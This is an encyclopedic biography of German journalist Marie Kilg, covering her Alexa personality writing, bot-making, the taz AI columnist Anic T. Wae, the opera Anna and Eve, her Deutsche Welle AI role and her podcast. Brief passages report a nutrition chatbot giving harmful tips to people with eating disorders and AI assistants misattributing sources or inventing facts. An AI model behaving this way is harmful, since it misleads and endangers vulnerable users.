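# Marie Kilg, German journalist and co-host of Der KI-Podcast

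## From journalism to Amazon's Alexa and building bots

Marie Kilg is a German journalist, product manager and consultant who specialises in artificial intelligence (AI). She co-hosts the weekly *Der KI-Podcast* ("The AI Podcast") with Gregor Schmalzried and Fritz Espenlaub. Before that, she helped write the German personality of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. She and a team created Anic T. Wae, a fictitious AI columnist, for the Berlin newspaper *taz*. As Chief AI Officer at Deutsche Welle, she built its central AI team.

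Several public broadcasters recur in her career. The podcast is a programme of ARD, the association of Germany's regional public broadcasters. Two ARD members produce it: Bayerischer Rundfunk (BR), which serves Bavaria and runs the news brand BR24, and SWR, which serves the south-west. Deutsche Welle (DW) is Germany's international broadcaster.

Most public information about her early career comes from interviews with her and short biographies on event websites. Speakers often write or approve such biographies themselves, so the biographies are better evidence of how she describes her work than of how much she contributed to a project.

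### Training and first bots

Kilg studied communication at LMU Munich. The student blogger giadaseverini (2019) profiled her in *Who's behind Alexa?* for the university's international students' blog, when Kilg was 24 and already at Amazon. Kilg recalled there that she had been interested in innovation and technology while working as a journalist. In 2023, Philine Janus and Nina Heinrich interviewed her for a podcast by Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, or bpb). In the bpb's *Transkript*, Janus introduces her as a trained journalist who began in traditional media and moved to Amazon in 2017, and Kilg confirms this. Her published biographies don't specify where she trained or which newsrooms she worked for. She was about 22 when she joined Amazon, so this first spell in journalism was probably short.

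Kilg started making bots, programs that post, answer or converse automatically, as a hobby. She told giadaseverini that she had found a website, Cheap Bots Done Quick, which promised to guide anyone through making one in 20 minutes, and that it worked. Her first was a "CV bot" that replied to texts with details of her work experience. Another suggested Halloween costumes, because she thought most people showed too little imagination about theirs. Its suggestions included "Goblin Title Examiner with shark fingers" and "Zombie Dietitian and Nutritionist with a spoon".

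Those two costumes each name a creature, then a job title, then an odd detail. A bot can produce phrases like these without learning anything. Its author writes a sentence with gaps and a list of words for each gap, and the program picks from the lists at random. The combinations can surprise even the author, who supplied every word.

She has given two reasons for taking up the subject. In 2019 she said that she had always loved the idea of talking to machines. In 2023 she told the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung that she had wanted machines to take work off her hands. She said she found the idea funny, knew it from science-fiction films and books, and was sometimes lazy.

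According to *Marie Kilg* (2026) by the International Literature Festival Berlin (ILB), where she was a guest in September 2026, Kilg trained her first neural network in 2017, the year she joined Amazon. A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, and training changes those values until the program's output matches a set of examples. Ready-made tools let people do this with little programming. Kilg may have used such tools, since she said in late 2019 that she could not "exactly program yet" and was taking courses in programming bots. She had found that people who did not love maths could learn the basics.

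One of Kilg's bots was called Judith Botler, a play on the name of Judith Butler, the American philosopher of gender. Janus described it as a social bot, a program that runs an account on a social network, and cited it as an example of the bots Kilg had developed for media companies and universities. Neither of them said when it ran, who commissioned it or what it posted.

### Writing replies for Alexa

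Kilg joined the Alexa team when the assistant was new in Germany. Amazon wanted people who knew the country well and could supply the cultural and language knowledge the system lacked, and it had people in the same role in many other countries. She started as an editor and later held other positions. In December 2019 she was an Alexa editor and content manager and was about to move to Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters. On her page on Ko-fi, a site for supporting creators with small payments, she lists product management for Alexa among her experience. Tech Show Frankfurt, a technology fair where she spoke in May 2026, credits her in *Marie Kilg* with contributing to product launches and to the assistant's German personality.

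Sources differ on how large a part Kilg played in developing Alexa's personality. Janus introduced her in an interview as the person particularly responsible for it, and Kilg did not object. Festival and trade-fair biographies describe her only as helping or contributing. Their wording is safer, because Kilg herself spoke of a "personality team" in the same interview.

The team handled requests that Alexa's other functions did not cover. Those functions carried out commands, such as turning on a light or setting a timer, and answered factual questions. Alexa used a weather service for questions about the weather, and Wikipedia or a database of people for a question such as the chancellor's birthday. Other teams at Amazon connected each kind of question to the right database.

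People also say things to a voice assistant that are neither commands nor factual questions. They thank it, wish it good morning, ask how its day was, or call it a "dumme Nuss", roughly a silly fool. A database couldn't supply good answers to such remarks, so Kilg and her colleagues wrote the replies by hand. Together, these replies formed what users experienced as Alexa's character. Kilg said Amazon wanted an assistant that was fun to interact with.

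She described the team as cautious and conservative. They wanted to know exactly what Alexa would say in each case, because they considered it far too risky to let an assistant improvise when it might say something racist, insult a user or spread false news. Handwritten replies removed most of that danger, since a person had thought about each sentence before customers heard it, but they covered only remarks that someone had foreseen.

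Choosing a bot's words also meant considering where it would be used. Kilg gave giadaseverini the example of a help centre's bot, which should probably avoid jokes because the people writing to it are already frustrated. She worried that an editor might build in bias without noticing, so she labelled her own bots as hers so that anyone upset by a reply could find out who was behind it. She did not think the law required this yet, but believed it should.

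### How a language model produces an answer

Kilg spoke with Janus and Heinrich in an episode that Audible, in *KI & Bildung* (2023), dates to 4 October 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Kilg contrasted this with her old job at Amazon, where a person had thought of a question and typed in an answer. Nobody had done that for ChatGPT, she said, so its replies were unpredictable.

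Kilg began her explanation of the training with the data, which she put at billions of pages of text, including much of the internet. She first said that the computer "reads" this text, then cautioned that it does not read as a person does. It goes through the text and registers patterns. One simple pattern is that a blank space turns up every few characters, usually followed by a letter. During training, the computer repeatedly guesses the next word, checks the guess against the actual word, records whether it was right and, if not, guesses again. Heinrich compared this to a fill-in-the-gaps exercise, and Kilg agreed.

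She deliberately left out the mathematics, though its core is short. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training program looks up the one that came next and calculates an error, normally −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model had assigned to it. The error is about 0.7 if *p* was 0.5 and about 4.6 if *p* was 0.01. The program then adjusts the model's internal values slightly to reduce that error and continues through the text. Each adjustment makes the model a little better at similar gaps later on, but the model does not normally retry the same gap immediately, so the picture of a computer guessing again until it gets the word right is a simplification.

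A model with only this training continues text plausibly, whether or not the continuation is welcome. Kilg explained that developers therefore add what she called a layer of human on top, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People chat with the model and give each answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and further training steers it towards the answers they liked. Developers often train a second model to predict the ratings, so that it can score far more answers than people could. Kilg said this stage is why ChatGPT is good at avoiding racist and dangerous statements, and why it tends to reply that it is only a chatbot and has no opinion.

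Human ratings make unwanted answers rarer, but they do not restore the control that the Alexa team had, because a fixed reply rules out such answers in every case it covers. In return, the model can respond to remarks that nobody foresaw.

Kilg also stressed how much human labour goes into such systems. To teach a program to recognise the mood of a reader's comment, people must go through hundreds or thousands of comments and mark each as positive, negative or neutral. Workers in countries such as Kenya and India, where wages are lower than in Europe, spend many hours sorting images or marking a machine's answers right or wrong. She compared computers with children, who need far fewer examples. A child may need only one cat to learn to tell cats from other things, while a computer needs millions of pictures.

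A few years earlier, Kilg would have said that bots could never be creative. She changed her mind partly because of an image generator that could design a chair in the style of an avocado, since much of what creative people do is combine known concepts in new ways. Heinrich objected that the creative part might be coming up with the idea of an avocado chair in the first place. Kilg accepted the point. She considered current AI systems tools, however surprising their output, because a machine has no goal at the start of the day and a person always gives it the task.

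Kilg had once been paid to make bots seem human, but she was not immune to the effect. In 2019 she noticed that people, herself included, treat bots like humans even when they know better, and she wondered whether the way machines talk might change how people talk to each other. In 2023 she said she knew that nothing lived or felt behind a chatbot but still caught herself wanting to thank it. She thought this was harmless as long as people stayed aware of it, but dangerous when they relied on the relationship or the advice. She mentioned a nutrition chatbot in the United States that had given harmful tips to people with eating disorders.

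### Teaching and talks on automated journalism

While still at Amazon, Kilg began explaining automation to journalists. In 2018 she gave a lecture on automation, voice and AI in journalism at Munich University of Applied Sciences. *Marie Kilg*, her profile in the speaker directory Speakerinnen, lists the lecture and an undated practical course on Twitter bots and automated journalism for people who teach journalists. In 2019 she gave a short talk at the Media Innovation Camp and appeared at the Zündfunk Netzkongress, where Franziska Eder interviewed her about why nobody needs to fear bots and how easy they are to make.

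Her most specialised appearance that year was on a panel about machine-written news at #nr19, the 2019 conference of the German journalists' association Netzwerk Recherche. The other panellists were Mathias Born of the Swiss publisher Tamedia and Martina Schories of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The programme billed her as a bot programmer, a more confident label than she gave herself in December. The panel discussed the older, rule-based kind of automation, which newsrooms can use to turn the large amounts of orderly data from elections and sports events into hundreds of reports within minutes. Journalists write many texts in advance, with different phrasings and transitions for different results, and the program selects the ones that fit the numbers. The organisers presented this as a way to automate particular tasks, not whole jobs.

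Kilg later set out the history of automated news texts in *Themenbriefing KI FON*, a briefing for newsrooms written with Körner. They write that such texts have existed since 2010 and started as simple fill-in-the-blank texts for earthquake warnings, sports results and local reports in the United States. Stock market, weather and election reports followed. The method needs standardised data and a routine form of text. Generative AI, which produces new text or images, needs neither, because it derives its own rules from its training data. It can therefore handle a much wider range of tasks, but its rules often remain unclear, and in some cases the sources it learned from are unclear too.

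With a template, journalists can approve the possible sentences before publication, much as the Alexa team did, and then mainly check the data, but with a language model they have to check each finished text. Kilg did not think this was a reason to avoid the technology. In *KI becomes kind of a virtual sparring partner*, Priller-Gebhardt (2023) asked her about the risks, and she answered that AI was no more dangerous than a Google search or research on Wikipedia, provided that journalists kept to their professional standards. She saw the risk in people using the technology without understanding its limits. Her comparison seems a little generous, because the chatbots of the time could invent a fact and give no source for it, whereas a search result at least leads to a page that a reporter can judge.

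By 2023, the machines that were meant to take work off Kilg had done so only in part. She recommended AI for dull jobs such as transcribing interviews, and for turning bullet points into a first draft when a writer is stuck. In her own writing, she asked chatbots to begin a text or continue one. She told the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung that the results were often not usable as they stood, but that even a bad suggestion could push her thinking in a new direction. She also used chatbots as a thesaurus, for example to find a more professional-sounding German word for "shady".

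## The AI newspaper columnist and the music theatre piece

On 26 November 2022, four days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, *taz* introduced Anic T. Wae, a columnist that Kilg and her team had invented. Language models generated the text published under that name. The column ran monthly in the printed paper until spring 2024, with about seventeen instalments. Its title, "Intelligenzbestie", literally means "intelligence beast" and is a joking German word for a very brainy person.

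### Making Anic T. Wae

Kilg explained the experiment in *Collaborating with More-Than-Human Columnists* (2023), a 14-minute talk at The Conference in Malmö, Sweden. The team wanted to find out what it would mean for an AI to write articles. She said they felt comfortable as Anic's parents because they wanted to give Anic as much independence as possible but still had to set some rules.

The comparison with parents slightly overstates how much character the model has of its own. A child has a character before anyone lays down rules, whereas a language model will continue a text in the voice of a pensioner, a minister or a robot, depending on the instructions and examples it is given. The models of 2022 also carried nothing over from one session to the next, so for Anic to sound like the same columnist in March and in April, people had to supply the character again each time or discard whatever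 did not fit it.

Anic had no human identity and was neither a man nor a woman. The German word for a columnist is either masculine (*Kolumnist*) or feminine (*Kolumnistin*). *taz* put an asterisk inside the word and the Munich media conference Medientage used a colon, two common ways of including every gender. In the transcript of Kilg's interview with the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, however, the host calls Anic a "Kolumnistin".

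After the column's first year, Medientage München invited Anic to a panel. The announcement, *Artificial thoughts on printed paper*, opens with a statement in Anic's name, in which the supposed author claims to have "witnessed the evolution of AI text generation" from its infancy to GPT-4 and looks forward to the event. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, four months into the column, so the team could use a much stronger model for most of the run. The statement otherwise reads like any conference guest's publicity. A program that keeps no memory between sessions cannot have witnessed that evolution, and somebody had to decide to publish the claim.

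Kilg told her audience in Malmö that AI cannot write stories, despite what many people fear, and that every step of the process takes a lot of human labour. Her own AI had a monthly column, so she seems to have meant that AI cannot write stories alone. With the models of the time, somebody had to choose a subject, write the request, compare the results, cut one to length and check it, and an editor had to agree to print it.

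Two years earlier, in September 2020, the British newspaper *The Guardian* had published a well-known opinion piece by GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, which it had asked to convince readers that robots come in peace. Axios' *Artificial journalism gets a trial run* (2020) described the piece as "written entirely by artificial intelligence". But Futurism's *Stream Of Consciousness* reported that GPT-3 had produced first drafts of eight different pieces, and that editors had spliced together parts of them. The editors said that this took less time than editing many human opinion pieces.

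A model can produce a different text each time it runs, so having several drafts to choose from improves the result more than a reader might guess. If each draft has a one in four chance of being fit to print, independently of the others, a person who asks for eight has about a 90 per cent chance (1 − 0.75⁸) of getting at least one good one. Readers see only that draft and may take it for the machine's normal standard.

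Kilg also used Anic as the main example in a book chapter on AI's role in journalism. The chapter opens a German collection that also covers journalism training, local media and cross-border investigations. She starts with what she calls the human nature of AI, then discusses how Anic was built, the labour behind AI and the design of the author's identity. She then turns to the methods and models that generate the text, and finishes with AI as a tool for journalists.

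*taz* announced the parting on 15 April 2024, in an article on five things that Anic's makers had learned. Well before then, Kilg had said in Malmö that a generated text can contain impressive poetry and emotion, but "that is still just humans feeling the human feelings". In her view, readers project emotions onto an object that has none.

### Was Anic the first?

Event organisers and Kilg's biographies present Anic as a first, but their claims differ. Some biographies limit the claim to German print newspapers, while another extends it to the world. The organisers in Malmö called Anic "the first non-human columnist", and Medientage München used "the first AI columnist", both without naming a country. Neuköllner Oper's *ANNA & EVE* (2024), the programme for her music theatre piece, credits her with bringing the first non-human newspaper columnist into a printed paper. *taz* announced "the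 first column by a non-human author", which could mean the first anywhere or only the first in *taz*.

Anic was not the first AI to write a newspaper opinion piece, because *The Guardian* had already experimented with GPT-3, which produced the words "now I can write this column". But that was a single article, while Anic had a name, a regular slot and a run of well over a year. Anic could therefore still have been the first regular AI columnist in a German print newspaper, which is plausible because models that could write a passable column were still new in 2022.

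The worldwide claim is much weaker. Supporting it would require searching newspapers in many languages, and none of the organisations that repeat it mentions such a search. It also depends on what counts as a columnist, since people chose and shaped what appeared under Anic's name.

### Anna and Eve

On 24 April 2024, nine days after the farewell to Anic, the Neuköllner Oper in Berlin premiered *Anna and Eve*. The theatre had invited Kilg and the composer Eva Kuhn to explore the possibilities and limits of music theatre with artificial voices. Kilg wrote the text. Fabian Gerhardt prepared the stage version and directed a cast of four, with nine musicians.

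According to the Neuköllner Oper's plot summary, Anna is a project manager at a large American technology company who has to develop an AI that makes people laugh and cry. Music seems the obvious way to do it, and her AI, Eve, is supposed to deliver hits. Eve must be as human as possible to please its users, so Anna feeds it data and chats with it day and night to develop its personality. The training also affects Anna, who comes to see the project as a being and forms a strange friendship with it, until her partner Vin feels that there are three of them in the relationship. When Eve "supposedly" starts to make its own decisions, Anna's job and private life are at risk.

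Kilg had once written personality for an American company's voice assistant. In the programme, she remarks that she signed confidentiality agreements with some former employers and that any resemblance to real people or events is pure coincidence. The theatre, however, told its audience that Eve's character drew on Kilg's real experience. The designer Ariane Stamatescu took ideas for Eve's costume from virtual influencers, computer-generated characters that advertise brands on social media.

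Anna's employer cares only whether Eve meets its launch benchmarks. Anna therefore has to treat Eve as a machine while training it to impress people with its humanity. Kilg had described a similar danger to the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung in 2023, when she imagined falling in love with a bot that somebody then switches off. The person in that example would be harmed even if the bot had no feelings.

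### Composing with AI

Kuhn began work in mid-2023, when music generators were still poor, and at first thought the plan could not succeed. She told ChatGPT to imagine it was a composer and to write a program for composing, with the numbers 1 to 60 standing for notes. This gave her simple musical structures in MIDI, a format that stores instructions for notes instead of recorded sound. For fun, she also tried a program her brother had written to generate artificial clinical trial data for cancer drugs. It produced some notes, but they had no musical grammar.

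She also tested several specialised music programs and found their results less interesting. Professor Nikrang's Ricercar was built for classical music, but the team wanted something closer to pop and musicals. Suno changed her mind. It learns from recordings and produces audio, including sung voices. Its second version came out in November 2023 and its third in March 2024, about a month before the premiere.

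Even then, Kuhn did much of the composing. She took openings, motifs, melodies and the occasional change of harmony from Suno and developed them herself. Longer pieces were impossible at first because the output broke off after about 20 seconds and became flat and predictable. The team also wanted one song made entirely with AI, and generated it as late as possible to get the best available version of the software. The published programme has "xxxx" in place of the song's title.

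Kuhn did not enjoy the process much. She said in the programme that it felt like cheating, as if she were not trying hard enough. She wrote a request, accepted or rejected the result, then changed the request and decided again, clicking up to 20 times a minute. She compared this to something between assembly-line work and addiction, and said it made her downright aggressive. She did not plan to take her own music fully in that direction. She thought film composers could face hard times and this was probably irreversible. But she expected audiences to keep coming to concerts and theatres to hear real people perform.

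Her colleagues disagreed about what the technology meant for art. Gerhardt thought that art as people knew it was coming to an end. He described people as retreating from trench to trench, looking for flaws in AI that would prove human superiority and finding fewer each time. But the more seriously he studied AI, the less he feared that it would overpower people, and he didn't expect it to develop free will or an agenda any time soon. Stamatescu was glad to take part in the change and wanted people to stop dividing things so strictly into real and unreal, or authentic and inauthentic.

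### Who answers for the machine

Kilg explains the idea behind the piece in a programme greeting that she signed jointly with ChatGPT and Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic. The play is set in the present and aims to show a realistic AI, with no consciousness, no goals of its own and no capacity to act for itself. She writes that people design these systems, copy themselves into them, are dazzled by the result and so get themselves into trouble without any help. In her view, AI is tempting because people can project whatever they like onto it, which makes it a welcome way to avoid responsibility. Below the three signatures is a joke that avoids responsibility in this way by blaming any errors in the text on the AI alone.

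The greeting uses the same trick in the middle. Kilg claims that the AI was allowed to read a PDF of the play and now asks whether people are losing the essence of being human in their drive to perfect things. The next paragraph interrupts with the objection that AI does not read, feel or ask, and a plea to readers not to be dazzled. In a note, the editors then invite readers to work out which passages the machine wrote and which Kilg wrote.

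That invitation resembles the test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Kilg had already co-founded the Turing Agency, which her biography in the programme describes as an "artistic agency for human-machine blurs" that encourages public discussion of AI.

The theatre's publicity did not always match Kilg's greeting. *Musiktheater Vernetzt* (Neuköllner Oper, 2024), an invitation to a workshop with Kilg called "Killing Eve?", says that Eve "becomes overpowering" in the play, while real AI tools are "still pretty limited". This Eve sounds much more capable than the realistic, goalless system Kilg described. The two accounts are compatible if Eve overpowers Anna only through Anna's attachment, as the word "supposedly" in the plot summary suggests. Gerhardt's stage version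 may also have given Eve more power than Kilg's greeting suggests. In the workshop, Kilg and the visitors were to break Eve down into its components and try out current AI tools.

Kilg's own language was sometimes looser than her warnings. She told the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung that she thought of bots as collaborators and did not much like calling them assistants. She added that they were only programs, but said they felt like a counterpart because they surprised her. Anic's supposed parents and the jointly signed greeting encourage the same feeling. Both projects depend on an illusion that Kilg then asks the audience to see through, but some readers of the monthly column will have come across the character without hearing the explanation.

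In Malmö, Kilg said that AI has no agency, that agency still belongs to the people who use it, and that they should treat it as a tool. She supported this partly by pointing to the human work at every step. That argument applies less to a system that carries out a long job unattended, because it needs less human work. Her conclusion about responsibility could still hold, since the owner of an unattended machine can have to answer for what it does.

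It is harder to say which people are responsible. A company trained the models behind Anic, the team instructed them and *taz* printed the result. Kilg's statement that humans are responsible for each step "in one way or another" does not settle who should answer for a false sentence in the finished column. At newspapers, the named author and the editors are usually responsible, but Anic could not take responsibility as a human author would.

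In June 2026, two German newspapers faced the opposite case, in which people had put their own names to AI-written text. According to MediaPost's *Two Top German Newspapers Publish AI-Written Articles* (2026), the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* deleted an AI-generated opinion piece by Mario Voigt, premier of the state of Thuringia. Mathias Döpfner, head of the publisher Axel Springer, criticised the deletion. The *Tagesspiegel* deleted an AI-written column by Stephan-Andreas Casdorff, its former publisher and editor-in-chief. Casdorff's byline concealed the use of AI, whereas Anic's had disclosed it but did not show much of the human work. Casdorff did not blame the AI, and admitted that he should have disclosed its use and should not have let the texts appear.

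## Innovation manager and Chief AI Officer at Deutsche Welle

Kilg worked at DW during the *taz* column and her first years on the podcast. She was part of DW Lab, one of the broadcaster's innovation units, and later became DW's Chief AI Officer. She had very probably left DW by May 2026.

### Her posts at DW

It is unclear when she joined DW. Her profile in the Speakerinnen directory, *Marie Kilg*, lists a talk on the metaverse and virtual and augmented reality at a DW conference in 2022. She may already have worked there, or DW may have invited her from outside. She was innovation manager by April 2023, when Priller-Gebhardt interviewed her under that title. In May 2024, the Berlin digital conference re:publica (2024) still introduced her as innovation manager at DW Lab, and also as "Technical Project Coordinator".

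Her re:publica biography describes the job as a mix of product management and journalism. A product manager decides what software should do, who it is for, and what the developers should build first. In a broadcaster's lab, that largely means finding out whether a new technology solves a problem that journalists or their audience have.

re:publica later updated the profile, *Marie Kilg*, to make her Chief AI Officer. The rest of the sentence stayed almost the same, so Kilg has "found her dream job" in both versions, and neither explains how her work changed. She took the new post some time after May 2024 and held it when she spoke at the Medientage in Munich, apparently in October 2025.

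Tech Show Frankfurt's speaker page for Marie Kilg credits her with setting up DW's central AI team and leading the development of its AI strategy. The International Literature Festival Berlin also credits her with building the team. Neither organiser gives the team's size or describes the strategy.

In *What is Deutsche Welle's approach to generative AI?*, DW's editor-in-chief, Manuela Kasper-Claridge (2023), set out to explain how the broadcaster would use AI and what crucial role journalists would keep in all its work. Borchardt (2024), in *You can't look at GenAI too fearfully*, interviewed her for a report by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Kasper-Claridge compared generative AI to the internet, social media and smartphones, and wanted DW to find as many opportunities in it as it could. Kilg's strategy presumably had to fit DW's general position,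 but these statements don't show what she added to it.

DW publishes in 32 languages, which gives it a practical reason to have a central team. If each language department chose its own tools, DW could pay for the same thing many times and have unpublished material scattered among many suppliers. b-future's *Fabian Lang*, a festival biography of a DW AI engineer, describes tools that analyse content in all 32 languages and simplify work from editing to distribution, but it does not place Lang in Kilg's team.

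The evidence that she has left DW is fairly strong. In May 2026, Tech Show Frankfurt billed her as an "AI Advisor" and put her work at DW in the past tense. Four months later, the Berlin literature festival called her a media consultant in *Marie Kilg* and also used the past tense for DW. She is still "currently" Chief AI Officer in her Speakerinnen profile. Someone has added the Frankfurt talk to that profile, but people often add a new talk without rewriting the introduction. She most likely left between October 2025 and May 2026. She also offers consulting, coaching and workshops through the Speakerinnen profile.

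### AI in the newsroom

In 2023, Kilg hoped that using AI for newsroom chores such as transcription would leave more time for research. She also gave the example of *Münchner Runde*, a BR talk show on which ChatGPT had enabled a robot called Pepper to take part in a discussion with the studio audience, though she added that this was hardly an everyday use.

Priller-Gebhardt asked Kilg who is liable when AI makes a mistake. Kilg replied that legislation was struggling to keep up. She then spoke about professional duty rather than legal liability, saying that most people in AI ethics and the media agreed that humans should not give up responsibility. She cited the German news agency dpa, whose new guidelines allowed AI only "under human supervision".

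Her comparison of AI with a Google search, in the same interview, depended on journalists upholding their professional standards. In October 2025, the EBU and the BBC published a study that helps to test this. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters, including DW, assessed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Some 31 per cent had serious sourcing problems, such as a missing or wrong attribution, and 20 per cent had major accuracy problems.

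The study does not directly refute Kilg, because it assessed the answers as the public would receive them, before any journalist had checked them, and did not put the same questions to an ordinary search engine. The assistants have also improved since 2025, so the error rates may be lower now.

But the results show how much depends on her condition about professional standards. A reporter who checks an AI answer will usually start with its sources, and sourcing was the most common weakness. If the assistant attributes a claim to the wrong article, the reporter has to find the right one before checking the claim.

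The risk also depends on the task. A reporter who has AI transcribe an interview or write up bullet points can check the result against the recording or the notes. A reporter who asks an assistant what happened yesterday has no original at hand to check the answer against. Kilg's claim is therefore most convincing for the jobs she most wanted to hand over, and weakest for research, where she made the comparison with Google.

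Google has since changed as well. Medientage München's *Future of Search*, the announcement of a panel in October 2025, reports that the company had introduced AI Overviews across the board. These generated summaries appear with the search results, so a journalist who "just googles" something may now read an AI answer first, and the two things Kilg compared in 2023 are no longer fully separate.

### The briefing for Media Lab Bayern

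Kilg gave a fuller and more cautious account in the briefing she wrote with Theresa Körner for Media Lab Bayern, a Bavarian centre for media innovation. The briefing is undated, but its examples suggest it was written in early 2024. It contains a glossary, forecasts, open questions, case studies and a reading list.

Kilg and Körner began by noting that most visits to news sites came through search engines and social media, but that readers might soon get the same information directly from a chatbot. Social media's share of traffic to leading US news sites had already fallen from 11.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.5 per cent in 2023. *The Atlantic* got 40 per cent of its online visits through Google, and a task force at the magazine had warned that AI summaries could cut off much of this traffic and the advertising income that depended on it. By October 2025 the Medientage organisers were reporting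 that AI Overviews had caused a sharp drop in traffic for many publishers, so this part of the forecast held up well.

The two authors were less sure what readers wanted. AI could adapt a story to a person's location, language or preferred format. But they asked whether many people might not want to type questions into a chat window, and might like having a journalist make the selection and tell the story in a particular way. They also asked how a newsroom could tailor its work to different groups and still create a sense of community.

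They found high expectations and little preparation in newsrooms. In the surveys they cited, 74 per cent of respondents expected generative AI to make newsrooms more productive. Only 29 per cent of news organisations had published guidelines, another 39 per cent were working on them, and 9 per cent were training staff strategically. The briefing gave journalists the slogan "Outsource the boring stuff, do what you do best!" but also listed risks, including staff who don't understand how the tools work, extra fact-checking, and workflows that need new quality controls.

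Kilg and Körner compared the guidelines that newsrooms had published. Most dealt with transparency, invented information, bias, data protection and the law. On human oversight, many organisations required a person to check AI-generated content before publication, or stressed that a human always bears the final responsibility. A newsroom could follow the second rule without the first by naming a responsible editor who never reads most of the texts and so would prevent very few mistakes.

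One case study covers the US technology site CNET, which had to admit in early 2023 that it had published AI-generated articles with errors and poor labelling. Kilg and Körner concluded that a lack of transparency can quickly destroy trust, and that it is tempting to fill a site with cheap articles designed to rank well in searches. In another, they described Hey_, a chatbot that the publisher Axel Springer had built for its tabloid *Bild*, as an early experiment with all the risks and weaknesses that involves.

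Other examples were more hopeful. Spotify planned to translate popular podcasts with cloned voices, which would cost less than human translation and might preserve what listeners liked about the original. The journalism school Reporterfabrik had used ChatGPT to build an editing tool based on the rules of Wolf Schneider, a well-known German authority on style. Kilg and Körner liked this tool because a fairly small team had turned an existing model into a product of its own.

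Kilg was more optimistic about jobs in her 2023 interview than in the briefing. She told Priller-Gebhardt that AI would change journalists' work more than earlier shifts had, but that journalism would survive because society needs people who take the time to explain complex matters. The briefing says that integrating and supervising AI could create work, but that employers often use automation as an opportunity to cut jobs. The two views are compatible, since journalism could survive with far fewer journalists.

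The reading list includes *Der KI-Podcast*, with a disclosure that Kilg co-hosts it, and *Natürlich intelligent*, a fortnightly AI newsletter she wrote for *Zeit Online*. She was therefore reporting on the AI industry for one publisher while helping a public broadcaster decide how to use the industry's products. This gave her practical knowledge that few reporters had, but it also meant readers needed to know about both roles.

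### What media companies will still be needed for

Kilg's talk at the Medientage AI summit, "The Librarians Reckoning", addressed what remains for media companies. The summit programme, Medientage München's *WTFuture?!*, called for short personal visions of a media world shaped by AI, followed by a joint discussion of which developments were realistic and which desirable. The other keynote speakers were the journalist Karen Hao and Elisabeth Gamperl of dpa.

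According to the summary in Kilg's Speakerinnen profile, she argued that AI can help journalists with research and managing information, and that it will change how they tell stories. She also argued that media companies will still be needed to verify facts and curate content, and hoped that they would combine human judgement with AI tools to serve audiences better.

The librarian in the title fits this division of labour. Librarians choose and organise books mostly written by others, and help people find the one they need. If machines can produce endless text, choosing and checking become more valuable relative to writing. The role is also more modest than many journalists would want, because it involves little going out to discover things that nobody has yet written down.

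The EBU results support her point about verification, because almost half the answers had a significant problem, which leaves human checkers plenty to do. The results don't show who will pay for the checking. A publisher funded by advertising earns nothing when a reader gets its verified facts from someone else's chatbot. Publishers were already trying to block the AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, or to sign paid partnerships with those companies. DW is publicly funded and depends less on advertising, but it too could lose contact with its audience.

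Another objection is that curation may not remain a human task, because AI systems can compare sources and rank articles. But if machines have no goals of their own, as Kilg told the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, people would still have to decide what the selection is for, even if a machine did most of it.

### Why organisations fail to adopt AI

By 2026, Kilg was also addressing organisations outside the media. On 7 May she gave a keynote at Tech Show Frankfurt, drawing on her work as a product manager and Chief AI Officer. The abstract, Tech Show Frankfurt's *Effective AI in an Age of Insecurity* (2026), opens with the observation that every organisation wants to adopt AI but few understand why it fails. She argues that simply telling staff to use AI does not work, because adoption "lives or dies on trust, narrative and behaviour".

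Trust depends first on whether employees believe AI is there to help or replace them. Someone who expects to be replaced has a good reason to keep quiet about a task that AI could do in half the time. Managers also affect trust, because they often demand a curiosity about AI that they don't show themselves.

Her second condition is that people can experiment without fear of judgement. Early attempts with a new tool often go badly, and an employee who expects ridicule will stop trying or try in secret. The third is infrastructure, including guardrails that make experiments safe. A journalist with no approved system for confidential documents, for example, must either avoid AI or paste the documents into a private chatbot account. If managers encourage AI use without providing a safe tool, the journalist is more likely to use the private account.

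The argument is plausible, but the abstract supports it with experience rather than data. Adoption can also fail because the tool isn't good enough, or because checking its output takes longer than doing the work by hand. In those cases, employees' distrust is justified and better communication would not help. A manager also cannot honestly promise that AI will replace nobody if the organisation plans to save money by cutting jobs, a use of automation that Kilg and Körner had described two years earlier.

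## Co-hosting Der KI-Podcast

Kilg's most regular public platform is *Der KI-Podcast*, which comes out every Tuesday. The team aims to answer large and small questions about AI and to separate facts from hype.

The programme probably began around the middle of 2023. ILB's *Fritz Espenlaub* (2026), a festival biography of Kilg's colleague, dates his start as co-host to 2023. *Der KI-Podcast*, an entry on the tracking site My Podcast Data, lists 103 episodes and chart positions up to 29 July 2025. Making that many weekly episodes takes almost two years, so if the count is as recent as the charts, the first episode came out by August 2023, or earlier if the team took breaks. The hosts' biographies do not include who at BR had the idea or when SWR joined.

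It is also unclear when Kilg joined. The Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung introduced her at some length in October 2023 without mentioning the podcast, and she said the introduction was correct. She was a co-host by the time she and Körner wrote their briefing for Media Lab Bayern, apparently in early 2024.

### The hosts and the format

Gregor Schmalzried, who leads the team, is a freelance technology journalist and consultant. According to Medientage's *Gregor Schmalzried*, he also teaches AI at Landshut University of Applied Sciences and published a book on the human side of the AI revolution, *Wir, aber besser* ("Us, but Better"), in November 2025. Fritz Espenlaub studied philosophy and economics and, according to Medientage's *Fritz Espenlaub*, worked at the OECD in Paris before training as a journalist at BR. He has hosted Deutschlandfunk series about the investor Peter Thiel and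 about OpenAI.

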